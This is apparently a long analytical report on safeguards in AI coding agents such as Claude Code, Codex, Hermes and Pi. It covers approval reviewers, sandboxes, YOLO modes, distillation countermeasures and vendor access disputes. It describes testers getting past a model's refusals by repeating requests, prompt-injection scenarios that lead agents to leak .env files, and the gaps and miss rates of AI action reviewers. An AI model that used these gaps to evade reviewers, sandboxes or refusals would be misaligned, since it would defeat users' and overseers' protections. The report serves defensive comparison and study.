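A model's refusals may be weak even when no one has altered them. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's cyber tasks, but the testers got past this by repeating the request a few times. A provider could notice such repeated attempts and suspend the account, but no provider sees them when the model runs on the user's own computer.

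| Safeguard | Closed model, from its provider | Open-weight model, hosted by a tool's maker | Open-weight model, on the user's computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Present | Present, unless further training weakened them | Present, unless someone removed them |
| Filters on requests and replies | The provider can run them | Only if the host adds them | Only if the user adds them |
| Monitoring and account bans | The provider can use both | The host can use both | None |
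| Improvements after release | The provider can update the model for everyone | The host can install a better version | The user has to download a better version |
| Withdrawal of a dangerous model | The provider can switch it off | The host can stop offering it, but other copies remain | Nobody can recall the copy |

The harness replaces little of this when the user has harmful intentions, because an approval prompt asks that same user for permission and the user can switch off the sandbox. Both can still protect an honest user whose agent makes a mistake or follows an injected instruction, and that user needs them more when the model is easier to hijack.

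Judged by the four conditions for survival, the trained refusals can be present and on by default but less effective than those in the model the harness used before.

### The case for open weights

Running a model privately also has advantages that a closed service can't fully match. A hospital or bank can let an agent work on confidential code without sending that code to the model's developer. A company that has tested one version can keep using it, because the developer can't change or retire it. The user pays only for computing. AISI acknowledges these benefits despite its warnings.

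Open weights also help people who study safeguards. Researchers can examine a model's internal workings and repeat an experiment years later on the same parameters. AISI has a team whose research requires this kind of access.

Some defenders already rely on these models. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, the company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports the argument that followed. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk, called this overstated, because ransomware groups can change their methods in a week, while hospitals take longer.

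A company with its own security staff can use an open-weight model quickly and however it chooses. A small hospital gains little from the model directly, but may face attackers who use it. Because open-weight models lag the best closed models by months, defenders with access to the closed models have some time to find and fix flaws before open-weight models reach the same level.

### Countermeasures against distillation

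Providers try to detect distillers, keep them out and make their models' outputs less useful for training. Anthropic has built classifiers that look for request patterns typical of distillation, and it shares signs of distillation with other AI companies. It has also tightened its checks on applicants for educational, research and start-up accounts, which distillers exploited most often.

Claude Code adds decoys, which are definitions of tools that don't exist, to the list of real tools in its prompt. Outsiders discovered them in the leaked source. Anyone who recorded a session for distillation would train the student model on a false list, and the student might later waste a step requesting a tool that its harness doesn't have.

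Nobody seems to have published how well the decoys work. Distillers have known to look for them since the leak, and could delete every tool that the teacher never used in a successful transcript. The decoys also offer no protection against people who send requests directly to Claude with their own tool list.

A more recent measure protects Claude's thinking blocks, the records of reasoning it may produce before replying. Distillers can edit the messages around a thinking block to help them extract the reasoning for training. Anthropic now stops new customers from editing these messages during a conversation on several models, including Claude Opus 5.5. On Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the restriction applies to all API users.

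This could also inconvenience the makers of rival harnesses. Some shorten old tool results when the context fills up, which greatly improved the scores in Lewis's test but changes the messages around earlier thinking blocks. Anthropic says it still supports legitimate changes of this kind, but developers have to make them in the ways it specifies. A fork that uses an older method may need new code to work with the latest models.

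Distillers can avoid many of these controls by buying records of other people's conversations. Tom's Hardware reports that foreign developers have bought logs of exchanges made through legitimate accounts. The requests came from real customers doing their own work, so they lack the repetition that Anthropic's classifiers look for. Such logs may even be better than invented tasks for training a coding agent, because they show what programmers actually ask for.

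## How approval checks and sandboxes fare when copied

The easier a model is to trick, the more its users depend on the harness's approval checks and sandbox. Most of the leading coding agents have approval checks of some kind, but several large ones have no sandbox. Approval checks with the same name can cover different actions, even when one team openly took the idea from another.

### Seven coding agents compared

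The table draws on Barbaste and colleagues' reading of source code. For Claude Code, Codex and Hermes, it also draws on the makers' posts and documentation. All dates are in 2026.

| Tool and date of the evidence | Approval rules | Default | Approval reviewer | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (source of March, posts up to October) | Rules and hooks that allow, ask or block | The reviewer decides on Pro, Max and Team plans | Yes | Optional |
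| Codex (0.144.1, July; documentation of May) | Rules that allow, ask or forbid, depending on how a command begins | Works freely inside the sandbox, asks the user before leaving it | Yes, off by default | On by default, for three operating systems |
| Gemini CLI (0.50.0, July) | Four modes, with a policy for each | Asks the user | None reported | Built in, for three operating systems |
| Mistral Vibe (2.19.1, July) | "Always", "ask" or "never" for each tool, plus path patterns and hooks | Runs common read-only commands, asks about others | None | None |
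| OpenCode (1.17.18, July) | Patterns compared with the parsed command | Allows almost everything inside the project | None | None |
| Hermes (0.18.2, July; documentation of November) | A list of dangerous commands, plus the user's own bans | The reviewer judges commands on the list, and others run | Yes | None of its own, but it can run commands in a container |
| Pi (0.80.6, July) | None, unless the user adds an extension | Runs everything | None | None, unless the user adds an extension |

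Some of these defaults are recent. Anthropic introduced the reviewer as a research preview on the Team plan (*Auto mode for Claude Code*), then made it the default on Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Companies on Enterprise plans still had to turn it on themselves. Hermes's reviewer was optional in July and on by default in November.

Forks such as Qwen Code, Roo Code and Kilo Code start with their upstream project's approval code, but a team that writes its own has to make many small decisions again. For example, OpenCode requires approval before the agent reads a ".env" file, which helps prevent password theft, while Mistral Vibe's file-writing tool requires approval before changing one, which helps prevent damage.

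Permanent approval also varies between tools. OpenCode uses a list of about 130 entries, written by a language model, to determine how much of a command identifies the action. Permanently approving one "git commit" command therefore allows other commits, but not every git command. In Hermes, permanent approval can cover a whole class of dangerous commands. Nous Research's *Security* shows a saved list with the entry "rm", the command that deletes files. Hermes silently approves commands that match the list in every later session, including unattended ones.

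Hermes also has a tool that suggests permanent approvals based on what the user has approved before. It never suggests recursive deletion, even if the user has approved it 100 times. The user can still permanently approve it by answering "always" to a prompt.

*ParseGap* (Li, November 2026) reported gaps in the command checks of all eight coding agents tested, including a flaw inherited from a shared parsing library.

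### How the approval reviewer spread

Claude Code, Codex and Hermes each have an approval reviewer. (Barbaste and colleagues' count of two adopters leaves out Hermes, although they describe its reviewer elsewhere in their study.)

The dates don't establish that OpenAI copied Anthropic, although Codex's reviewer has been presented as a move towards Claude Code's design. Vaughan (2026), in *Guardian Review IDs, Timeouts and Delta Transcripts*, writes that OpenAI's developers merged their reviewer, Guardian, into Codex on 13 March. Anthropic announced Claude Code's reviewer, called auto mode, on 24 March, according to *Claude Code Auto Mode*. Both companies had users who were tired of approving commands, so the companies may have arrived at the idea separately.

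Hermes's developers acknowledge in a code comment that they took the idea from Codex. A copy of Hermes's documentation from 5 April, hosted by Mintlify, describes Hermes's reviewer as "inspired by" Codex's Smart Approvals, the feature that used Guardian. Hermes therefore had its own version no more than 23 days after OpenAI's developers merged theirs, and before OpenAI formally released the feature in late April under its current name, Auto-review.

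This was much faster than the spread of hooks, which took at least five months to get from Claude Code to Codex. Guardian's code and policy text were public, and a basic reviewer needs little more than a prompt and one extra model request.

### What the three reviewers see and decide

In Claude Code, fixed rules first allow actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, and edits inside the project. Most other actions go to the reviewer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes its two stages:

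1. A model reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, then gives a one-word answer on whether to block the latest action. Its instructions tell it to block if in doubt.
2. If the answer is to block, the model looks at the same material again and reasons about it before deciding. The action runs if the model now considers it safe.

Codex's reviewer covers fewer actions because commands that stay inside Codex's sandbox run without review. The reviewer judges actions that would otherwise require the user's approval, such as contacting a website or writing outside the project. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes it as a second Codex agent, which can make read-only checks if it needs more information.

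Hermes checks each command against its list of dangerous patterns and sends only the matches to the reviewer. Barbaste and colleagues found that the reviewer must answer "approve", "deny" or "escalate" (ask the user), in at most 16 tokens.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information it sees | The user's messages and the agent's tool calls | A shortened conversation, including tool results, and the exact action | The flagged command; the documentation mentions no conversation |
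| Decisions it can make | Allow or block | Approve or deny, with a reason | Approve, deny or ask the user |
| After repeated denials | After 3 in a row or 20 in a session, the user takes over | After 3 in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews, Codex stops the agent's turn | No limit documented |
| If the reviewer gives no usable answer | Not documented | The action does not run | Not documented |

OpenAI shows its reviewer tool results, the text that comes back from files, web pages and commands. Anthropic hides them from its reviewer because an attacker could plant instructions in them. It also hides the agent's own messages so that they can't influence the reviewer's decision. But this means the reviewer can't check where a detail came from. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, the reviewer can't determine whether the agent looked it up or made it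 up.

Codex's reviewer can look for the number in the tool results, but it also reads any hostile text they contain. When Anthropic gave its reviewer the agent's messages and the tool results, the reviewer became worse at recognising actions that went beyond the user's request. That result may not apply to OpenAI's model and instructions.

#### One harmful upload in three tools

Suppose a web page tricks an agent into uploading the project's ".env" file to a stranger's website. Assume each tool has its reviewer on and every other setting at its default.

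In Claude Code, the reviewer receives the upload command but not the web page. The reviewer is meant never to approve sending secrets to an outside address, so it should block the upload regardless of why the agent attempted it.

In Codex, the sandbox has no network access, so the agent has to request permission to leave it. The reviewer sees the request and probably the page's text. The reviewer's policy covers leaks of private data, so it should refuse the request.

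In Hermes, the upload may never reach the reviewer, because Nous Research's list of dangerous patterns includes downloading a script and running it immediately, but not an ordinary upload. Adversa AI's *Hermes Agent Security Risks* also points out that, by default, Hermes runs commands on the user's computer without isolation. Adversa AI sells security products, but Barbaste and colleagues reached the same conclusion by reading the code.

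#### What Hermes lost and gained

Hermes's developers copied the idea of Codex's reviewer but not the sandbox that determines what it reviews. Codex requires approval for an unfamiliar command if the command needs access that the sandbox denies, while Hermes requires approval only if someone has added a matching pattern to its list.

Hermes's reviewer also has less room than Codex's to explain its decision, since a 16-token answer can't contain much of a reason. In May, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* described a graded policy for Codex. Low- and medium-risk actions can go ahead if the policy allows them, high-risk actions also need enough authorisation from the user, and critical-risk actions never go ahead. Codex's main agent receives the reason for a denial, so it can look for a safer method.

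Hermes's reviewer has its own advantages. It can pass uncertain cases to the user, and it works with any model the user chooses, whereas Codex's reviewer used GPT-5.4 Thinking at launch. However, Hermes's April documentation recommended a fast, cheap model, and OpenAI found in its own tests that more powerful models were better at recognising both risks and the user's intentions.

Nous Research has also changed what the reviewer does. In April, it approved low-risk commands and sent high-risk ones to the user. By November, it refused commands it considered clearly dangerous and asked the user only about uncertain ones. The change protects users who approve everything out of habit, but the reviewer may also refuse a dangerous command the user wants to run.

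### How well the reviewers work

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published test results for their reviewers. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) tests OpenAI's reviewer on real requests from inside the company and on invented dangerous cases.

| Test | Claude Code's reviewer | Codex's reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions it blocked | 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls | 0.9% of requests to leave the sandbox |
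| Actions beyond the user's request that it missed | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of invented cases |
| Attacks or data leaks that it missed | 5.7% of 1,000 invented data leaks | 0.7% of invented prompt injections |

The companies used different cases, so the columns can't show which reviewer is better. Real cases may also be harder than invented ones. Anthropic's 17% is uncertain because it comes from 52 cases, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%.

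In Anthropic's results, the first stage of review alone blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of excessive ones. Adding the second stage reduced unnecessary blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. A developer who copied only the quick first stage would therefore have a reviewer that missed fewer excessive actions but interrupted ordinary work about 20 times as often.

#### Reviewers compared with people

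A copied approval prompt relies on the user to recognise danger. Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers, who had to approve commands while working on coding tasks. In each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with an obviously dangerous command. The testers refused it in 13.6% of cases, while Claude Code's reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

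The testers knew they were in an evaluation and were not working on their own projects. They might have been more careful with their own files, where they had more to lose. But in normal use, Claude Code's users approve 97% of prompts, which also suggests that many hardly read the text.

Anthropic was evaluating its own product, and the result applies to Anthropic's reviewer and model. A rival can't assume that a similar feature with a cheaper model would block close to 89%.

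#### The model's part in the result

Anthropic also paid Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, to compare Claude Code and Codex on 72 prompt-injection scenarios, with ten attempts at each. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Product and model | Reviewer on | Reviewer and other permission checks off |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Code, with recent Claude models | 0% | 0.09% on average |
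| Codex, with GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% | 19.03% |

Codex's safeguards prevented about 69% of the attacks that succeeded without them. That figure includes the effects of both the approval checks and the sandbox, because the test without safeguards used Codex's Full Access mode, which has neither.

The Claude models resisted nearly every attack without Claude Code's reviewer, so the reviewer had almost nothing left to prevent. Most of the gap between the two products therefore came from the models. Developers who copy the reviewer but use a model that is easier to trick can't count on an attack success rate near zero.

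The comparison has other limits. The attackers had designed their attacks against an older Claude model, which could have made the attacks more or less effective against GPT-5.6 Sol. Trajectory Labs gave both products the same browser connection instead of each company's own. OpenAI had also updated Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

#### Reviewers need maintenance

A reviewer's instructions can go out of date like a browser component. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks attacking Claude Code's reviewer for Anthropic. Anthropic then gave the reviewer more information, such as whether a repository is public. The share of all Apollo's attacks that the reviewer missed fell from 12% to 7%.

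Developers who worked from the Claude Code source exposed in March don't have these improvements unless they made similar ones themselves. They also don't have the program on Anthropic's servers that checks tool results for injected instructions and adds a warning for the agent. Codex's policy is public, so a fork's developers can copy any updates, but they still have to test how well the policy works with their own model.

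### Where the sandbox has spread, and what it costs

Codex uses a different sandbox for each operating system:

- On Linux, a program called Bubblewrap gives each command a view of the disk in which only certain folders are writable, and seccomp restricts what the command can ask the operating system to do.
- On macOS, Seatbelt applies a profile of permitted actions.
- On Windows, commands run with reduced rights, and file permissions limit what they can read and write.

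By default, commands have no network access and can write only to the project and temporary folders. Some parts of the project are read-only, including the ".git" folder, which contains the project's history and settings. Git can run programs named in that folder, so a command that could edit it might leave something harmful to run later outside the sandbox. A competitor that copied only the general rule, "write inside the project", would miss this protection.

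Pi's sandbox extension uses sandbox-runtime, the open-source software behind Claude Code's own sandbox. This spares Pi's developers most of the work of building a sandbox, and they can adopt Anthropic's fixes without rewriting them. A user who installs the extension should get roughly the same limits on the tools it covers as in Claude Code. But the sandbox is off in both products until the user sets it up.

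OpenCode and Hermes have no sandbox of their own, despite their size. OpenCode's code uses the word "sandbox" for a separate working copy of the project. This copy keeps the agent's edits apart from the user's, but it doesn't stop a command from reading other files or contacting a website.

Hermes can run commands somewhere other than the user's computer, for instance in a Docker container. It skips its dangerous-command checks there because the container is supposed to protect the user's computer. In the July version, the checks applied again if the container had access to a folder on that computer. The user's own bans on commands apply everywhere.

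#### The work of building and running a sandbox

Barbaste and colleagues describe the operating-system sandbox as one of the features that take the most work to build, at several thousand lines of code or more. Hermes's developers were evidently able to build a large safety feature, given the size of their approval module, but they put the effort into recognising dangerous commands and hostile text.

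A sandbox also needs continuing work as operating systems change. When OpenAI switched its Linux sandbox to Bubblewrap, Codex stopped working with the first version of Windows Subsystem for Linux, which lets people run Linux programs on Windows. The sandbox also doesn't work inside some Docker containers, where OpenAI advises users to switch it off and rely on the container.

According to Vaughan's *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026), OpenAI also made the sandbox stricter on Linux and Windows in version 0.150.0. It now fails closed, blocking forbidden paths where it previously allowed them. A fork made from the July version would lack this change unless its developers added it.

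Sandboxes also create work for users. Anthropic describes its sandbox as safe but demanding, because each new ability needs its own settings and anything that requires the network breaks the isolation. This helps explain why Anthropic made the reviewer the default and left the sandbox optional.

However, the sandbox can make a reviewer cheaper to run by reducing the number of actions it has to check. Trębacz and colleagues give an example based on OpenAI's own use, in which 10,000 actions led to only 720 reviews because the other 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. Reviewing every action would take almost 14 times as many requests to a model. The real difference would be smaller, since fixed rules could approve harmless actions such as reading a file. But a developer who copies the reviewer without the sandbox has to pay for more reviews or let more actions run without review.

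### Whether a partial sandbox misleads users

Pi's developers argue that leaving out a sandbox can be safer. They write in their documentation that a partial sandbox inside the program "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". A user who believed that the whole agent was confined might run it on a stranger's project, even though some of the agent's code still had full access to the computer. Pi therefore runs with the user's permissions and leaves users to choose their own isolation, such as a virtual machine.

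This argument has some merit. Users could easily overlook, for instance, that Codex's sandbox doesn't cover MCP tools. A clear warning may also lead experienced users to choose stronger isolation than a coding agent provides.

But the argument is weaker against a sandbox that the operating system enforces, because the limits still apply if the agent or a command tries to get around them. OpenAI also doesn't expect the sandbox to protect users alone. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes how the company uses three layers for its own staff:

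- Codex has to run inside the sandbox, and staff can't switch to full access.
- The reviewer judges requests to leave the sandbox.
- A network policy allows expected websites, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

If the reviewer wrongly approves a request to contact a website on the blocked list, the network policy can still stop it. If an injected instruction tells the tool to delete the user's photographs, the sandbox stops the command unless the reviewer approves running it outside the sandbox. Each layer has gaps, but an attack has to get past all the layers that apply to it.

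Pi's approach depends on users reading the warning and then setting up protections themselves. A quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions in June started with permission checks off, which suggests that many people prefer convenience. Users who install Pi and change nothing have no sandbox and no approval prompts, so they are less protected than users of Codex's default settings.

A developer can also include a partial safeguard and explain its limits, as Nous Research does with Hermes. In the documentation, Nous Research warns that a ban on a command isn't a sandbox, because a script or a renamed program could do what the banned command does. That warning addresses the misunderstanding that worries Pi's developers, and the ban still gives users some protection.

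### The option to approve everything

Settings that turn off approval have spread as widely as the approval checks. Codex, Gemini CLI, Mistral Vibe and Hermes all have a setting called "YOLO" ("you only live once") that approves everything. Claude Code's option is called "--dangerously-skip-permissions". The shared name suggests that the developers knew of one another's products, but it is weak evidence of copying because "YOLO" was already popular slang.

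Codex's "--yolo" option turns off both approval prompts and the sandbox, but users who only want to avoid interruptions can turn off the prompts and keep the sandbox. Hermes has no sandbox by default, so its YOLO mode leaves much less protection in place than turning off only the prompts in Codex.

Hermes refuses a short list of commands even in YOLO mode. Barbaste and colleagues counted twelve patterns on the list in July, including ones for commands that erase or format the whole disk or shut down the computer. The user's own bans also apply, so a user could turn on YOLO mode and still stop the agent from forcing a change onto a shared repository.

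Hermes also reads the system setting for YOLO mode only at startup. Otherwise, a malicious skill could trick the agent into changing the setting during a session. Other developers could copy the list and this precaution with little code, but the list only catches commands that match it and does not protect against theft.

Some users effectively approve everything without choosing such a mode. In June, 43% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had a rule allowing any command that starts with a program such as Python. Python can delete files or send data, so such a rule is almost the same as allowing every command. OpenAI found similar rules among its own staff, and one person had permanently allowed Codex to start another copy of itself in YOLO mode.

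Claude Code now ignores these broad rules while the reviewer is on, whereas OpenAI's documentation advises Codex users to write narrower ones. If a rival copied the reviewer but let old permissions take priority, the reviewer would not check some of the most dangerous commands.

OpenAI has also removed the "--full-auto" option, which let Codex work inside the sandbox without asking for approval. Many people used it in automated scripts, and Vaughan reports that OpenAI added a warning before removing it. OpenAI also retired a stricter setting called "untrusted", under which Codex asked before running any command that wasn't a known safe read. A fork made before August could therefore still have both.

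### Omnigent: one set of rules for several agents

A company that uses several coding agents has to write its rules separately for each one. Omnigent, which Databricks released as open source in June 2026, lets the company run agents such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, Hermes and Pi under one common set of rules.

Help Net Security's *Omnigent* describes rules that an administrator sets for everyone, a developer sets for an agent, and a user sets for one session. A rule can allow an action, block it or refer it to a person, and it can also limit spending.

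When Claude Code is about to run "git push", its hook requests a decision from Omnigent. If an administrator has banned the command for every agent, Omnigent rejects it and Claude Code doesn't run it. Omnigent uses Cursor's and Hermes's hooks in the same way, and it responds to permission requests from agents connected through ACP.

Omnigent therefore depends on each vendor to call the hook or send the request before the action happens. It blocks the action if its own check malfunctions, but it can't check an action that isn't reported to it. Codex's first hooks, for example, didn't run before tool calls, so they couldn't have enforced this ban. A vendor could also unintentionally weaken Omnigent's rules by changing a hook in an update.

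Omnigent's developers test whether agents respect a refusal, but as of July they had run live checks on only four of its 23 connections to other harnesses. For the rest, they relied on best-effort descriptions of what each harness supports.

The sandbox gives some protection that doesn't depend on hooks. Like Codex, Omnigent uses Bubblewrap on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS. It also blocks network addresses that the company hasn't allowed and can keep passwords away from the agent. The agent gets a fake access token, and a separate program replaces it with the real one when a request leaves the sandbox. If an injected instruction made the agent reveal its token, only the fake one would leak.

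But even the sandbox differs between agents. Omnigent runs Claude Code in Omnigent's own sandbox but relies on Codex's built-in one, so a flaw in Codex's sandbox would still affect Omnigent's users. On Windows, Omnigent can limit an agent's computing resources and stop the programs it started, but it doesn't restrict access to files or the network. Help Net Security reports that Windows users who want file and network restrictions have to use another system, such as Windows Subsystem for Linux.

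## Limits on copying and duties on those who copy

Omnigent works only as long as other vendors let it connect to their products. Vendors sometimes refuse, and they have several ways to keep rivals from copying or using their work:

| Means | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Closed source | Forks and line-by-line comparison | Reading the documentation, watching the product work, inspecting the installed program |
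| Contract terms against competing products | Open use of the vendor's models by a rival who has accepted the terms | Copying by people who were never customers, and breaches that nobody notices |
| Technical checks on accounts | Use of a cheap subscription in another company's tool | Access with an API key, and tools that imitate the official one well enough |
| Withdrawal of model access | The vendor's direct supply to a rival product | Other companies' models, and sometimes the users' own API keys |

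An API key is a code that lets a program call a model directly, usually at a price per token.

### Closed source and contract terms

Keeping a tool's source code closed prevents others from forking it but not from reimplementing its features. When Google released the coding agent Antigravity CLI in May 2026, its public repository contained a README file and an animated demo but no source code. In primaprashant's thread *Gemini CLI will stop working from June 18, 2026*, a commenter said they had a few agents examine the installed program and learned more this way than from the documentation. The agents found a tool for controlling the Chrome browser and an optional sandbox built on macOS's Seatbelt.

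Contract terms can forbid copying that keeping source code closed doesn't prevent. VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third party harnesses* quotes Anthropic's commercial terms, which forbid customers to use Claude "to build a competing product or service" or to reverse engineer it. Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access in August 2025. By January 2026, xAI staff had also lost access to Claude, which they had been using through Cursor.

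A vendor can choose when to apply such a broad term. Anthropic supplied models to Cursor, for example, even though Cursor's agent competes with Claude Code. A strict reading of the term could also hinder safety work. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI had been using Claude to benchmark its own models and test safety responses.

### Anthropic blocks subscription logins from other tools

In January 2026, Anthropic's Max plan cost $200 a month, while one user estimated that a month of heavy use could cost more than $1,000 with an API key. OpenCode and some other tools let people use their Anthropic subscriptions by sending the same identifying headers as Claude Code, so Anthropic's server treated these tools as Claude Code.

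Anthropic began rejecting these requests on 9 January. Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, wrote that the company had "tightened our safeguards against spoofing the Claude Code harness". He said that unofficial harnesses caused bugs and usage patterns that Anthropic couldn't diagnose. The new checks also banned some accounts by mistake. PiunikaWeb's *Anthropic reportedly blocking non official Claude API connections* (2026) reports that Anthropic lifted the known bans but kept the restriction.

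Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* currently bars other developers from offering a Claude.ai login in their products or sending requests through their users' subscriptions, but it allows them to use API keys. A company may also install Claude Code in its own product if it doesn't modify the program or remove any of its login methods. Unlike an open-source licence, this condition keeps the program's safeguards in place, though users can still switch off the permission checks in the settings.

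OpenCode's developers quickly found another supplier, working with OpenAI to release a version that accepted ChatGPT Plus and Pro subscriptions. According to aicentral's *Escape Velocity*, OpenAI also let OpenHands, Roo Code and Pi accept these subscriptions.

OpenCode gained 18,000 GitHub stars in the two weeks after the block, which suggests that the dispute brought it a lot of attention. aicentral puts OpenCode's monthly users at 650,000 within five months of its launch in June 2025, and at 7.5 million in a count made in June 2026 or later. It is unclear how much of this growth came from the dispute, because OpenCode was already growing fast and the ChatGPT logins would have attracted people anyway.

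OpenCode's growth also exposed more people to its permissive defaults. Kilo Code's users may get the same defaults, since its developers have rebuilt its backend on OpenCode, but that depends on what those developers added.

Nor did Anthropic's checks put an end to imitation, since Pi's July code still imitated Claude Code's requests.

### Google replaces Gemini CLI for individual users

Google announced the change from Gemini CLI to Antigravity CLI on 19 May 2026. Lyalin and Mullen (2026), in *An important update*, explained that users now needed several agents working together and that Google wanted to focus on a single product. Antigravity CLI kept Gemini CLI's skills, hooks, subagents and extensions, but not all of its other features.

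On 18 June, Gemini CLI stopped working for individuals who used it for free or through a Google AI Pro or Ultra subscription. Companies with a Standard or Enterprise licence kept their access. FOSS Force's *Gemini CLI's Short Life and Google's Antigravity Bait‑and‑Switch* (2026) objects that Google pushed a community towards a closed tool after its members had spent a year building on an open one.

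Paying Pro and Ultra subscribers also lost access, so FOSS Force is only partly right that the change spares people who pay. Brethof AI's *Gemini CLI review* found in October that the tool still worked with a free API key, though one task used up the day's allowance for the Flash model.

Although Google has replaced Gemini CLI with a closed-source tool, forks such as Qwen Code can keep using the code Google has already published, because the Apache licence is irrevocable. A copy of The Register's *Bye-bye, Gemini CLI; Google's gone and swapped you for a closed-source AI* quotes Lyalin's promise to keep the repository open and to keep updating it for enterprise customers, including with security fixes. Brethof AI found that weekly releases were still appearing in October.

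Qwen Code's developers can therefore still copy the fixes that Google publishes for Gemini CLI, but not fixes made only in Antigravity. Part of Antigravity's harness runs on Google's servers, so a leak like Anthropic's would not expose all of it.

### OpenAI's notice to Cursor, and the reversal

OpenAI threatened to withdraw its models from Cursor after SpaceX bought the company, but in the end it didn't.

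| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 August | SpaceX completes its $60 billion purchase of Cursor. |
| 28 August | OpenAI gives notice, with a proposed shutoff date of 12 November. |
| 12 November | OpenAI extends access without setting a new date. |
| 30 November | SpaceX renames the product Grok Build. |
| 2 December | OpenAI and SpaceX announce a new agreement. |

OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it would give Cursor no future models. It couldn't be confident that SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms, it said, because Elon Musk's companies had broken contracts before. It wrote that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI, now part of SpaceX, had violated OpenAI's terms of service. The contract with Cursor gave OpenAI only a limited time to cancel after a change of owner. OpenAI also cited its responsibility for how customers would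 use Astra, its next model.

In December, OpenAI reversed its plan to cut off Grok Build's access to its models. Constantin reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (2026) that the product now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. OpenAI credited technical progress by both teams. According to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026), the agreement includes stronger protections on the use of OpenAI's models and their outputs, but neither company disclosed the financial terms. The companies have not explained the protections, so outsiders can't judge whether these solve the problem OpenAI described in August.

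### Codex Security: a public client and a gated scanner

OpenAI has also published a program while withholding its most valuable part. Codex Security looks for vulnerabilities in a repository, checks whether they are real and suggests fixes. In July 2026, OpenAI released its command-line client under an open licence. The scanner behind the client remained a limited beta for approved customers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI open-sources Codex Security, but gates the scanner*).

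Anyone can therefore inspect the client to see how it handles their code. A developer could fork it, but would have to supply another scanner. Running the scanner only on OpenAI's servers protects the company's work better than closed source does, because examining the installed program can't reveal code that isn't in it.

### Safety or competition?

Critics see commercial motives behind these restrictions. Garry's List's *Anthropic anti competitive tactics* accuses Anthropic of banning its most engaged users, and the programmer David Heinemeier Hansson called the January block "very customer hostile". Others were more sympathetic, including a developer known as banteg, who pointed out that Anthropic could have closed accounts or charged users API prices retroactively.

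Anthropic's block is hard to justify on safety grounds. It removes a cheaper way to use Claude in OpenCode, but a customer with an API key can still run the same model there with no sandbox. A narrower argument for the block is that a provider can detect abuse more easily when it knows which program is sending requests. But Anthropic could have allowed OpenCode to identify itself honestly, as OpenAI did for ChatGPT subscribers. The difference in price explains the restriction better, and it is a legitimate reason to limit a flat-rate plan.

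Google's announcement gave product reasons and made no safety claim.

The Cursor case is harder to judge. OpenAI's worry about breach of contract was specific, and a company that can't trust a large customer has reason to stop supplying it. But developers could have kept using OpenAI's models in Cursor with their own API keys. SpaceX might still have been able to collect the models' replies, since any harness receives them, but OpenAI would have gained direct contracts with those developers and the power to close individual accounts.

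IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argued that the withdrawal turned model access into a competitive tool and strengthened Codex. OpenAI's reversal doesn't settle the matter either, because the reasons for it are unconfirmed. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* relays TechCrunch's guesses that OpenAI wanted more revenue before its stock-market listing and that SpaceX hoped to sell OpenAI computing power.

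OpenAI's limits on access to Codex Security have the clearest safety rationale of these examples, since a program that finds flaws in a customer's code can also find them in other people's code. The limits also let OpenAI choose who can use a product that competes with Anthropic's Claude Security. These two motives don't conflict, and the beta may be limited just because the product isn't finished.

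### What the MIT and Apache licences require

Someone who forks an open-source coding tool has duties under its licence, but these don't include keeping the safeguards.

The MIT licence, which covers VS Code's source, lets anyone use, change and sell the code. Its only condition is that copies include the copyright notice and the text of the licence. The Apache License 2.0, which covers Gemini CLI and Cline, has several more:

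- The fork's developers must give recipients a copy of the licence.
- They must mark the files they changed.
- They must keep existing copyright, patent, trademark and attribution notices in the source, and pass on the credits in the project's NOTICE file if it has one.

The Apache licence also grants rights to the contributors' patents but not to their trademarks, which is one reason forks have new names. Both licences disclaim any warranty.

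A company could delete the sandbox, switch off every approval check and sell the result without breaching either licence. The Apache licence would require it to mark the files it changed, but not to tell users that it had removed a protection. Both licences also allow a fork's developers to keep their own changes secret, as Cursor's did.

### Licences that restrict behaviour

Some developers use licences to restrict what people do with their models. The best-known are the Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL). BigScience, a large research collaboration, used one for its language model BLOOM in 2022. These licences forbid uses such as breaking the law or harming children, and anyone who passes on the model must impose the same restrictions on the next user.

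These licences usually restrict what people do with a model, not which safeguards they keep. However, the 2025 version of Nvidia's Open Model License automatically ends a user's rights if they disable a guardrail in the model without substituting a similar one suitable for the intended use. A harness licence could contain the same clause about a sandbox. Nvidia's clause doesn't require the original guardrail to be effective.

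The licence for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, the model behind Cursor's Composer 2, adds one condition to the MIT licence, and it is unrelated to safety. Products with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must display the model's name.

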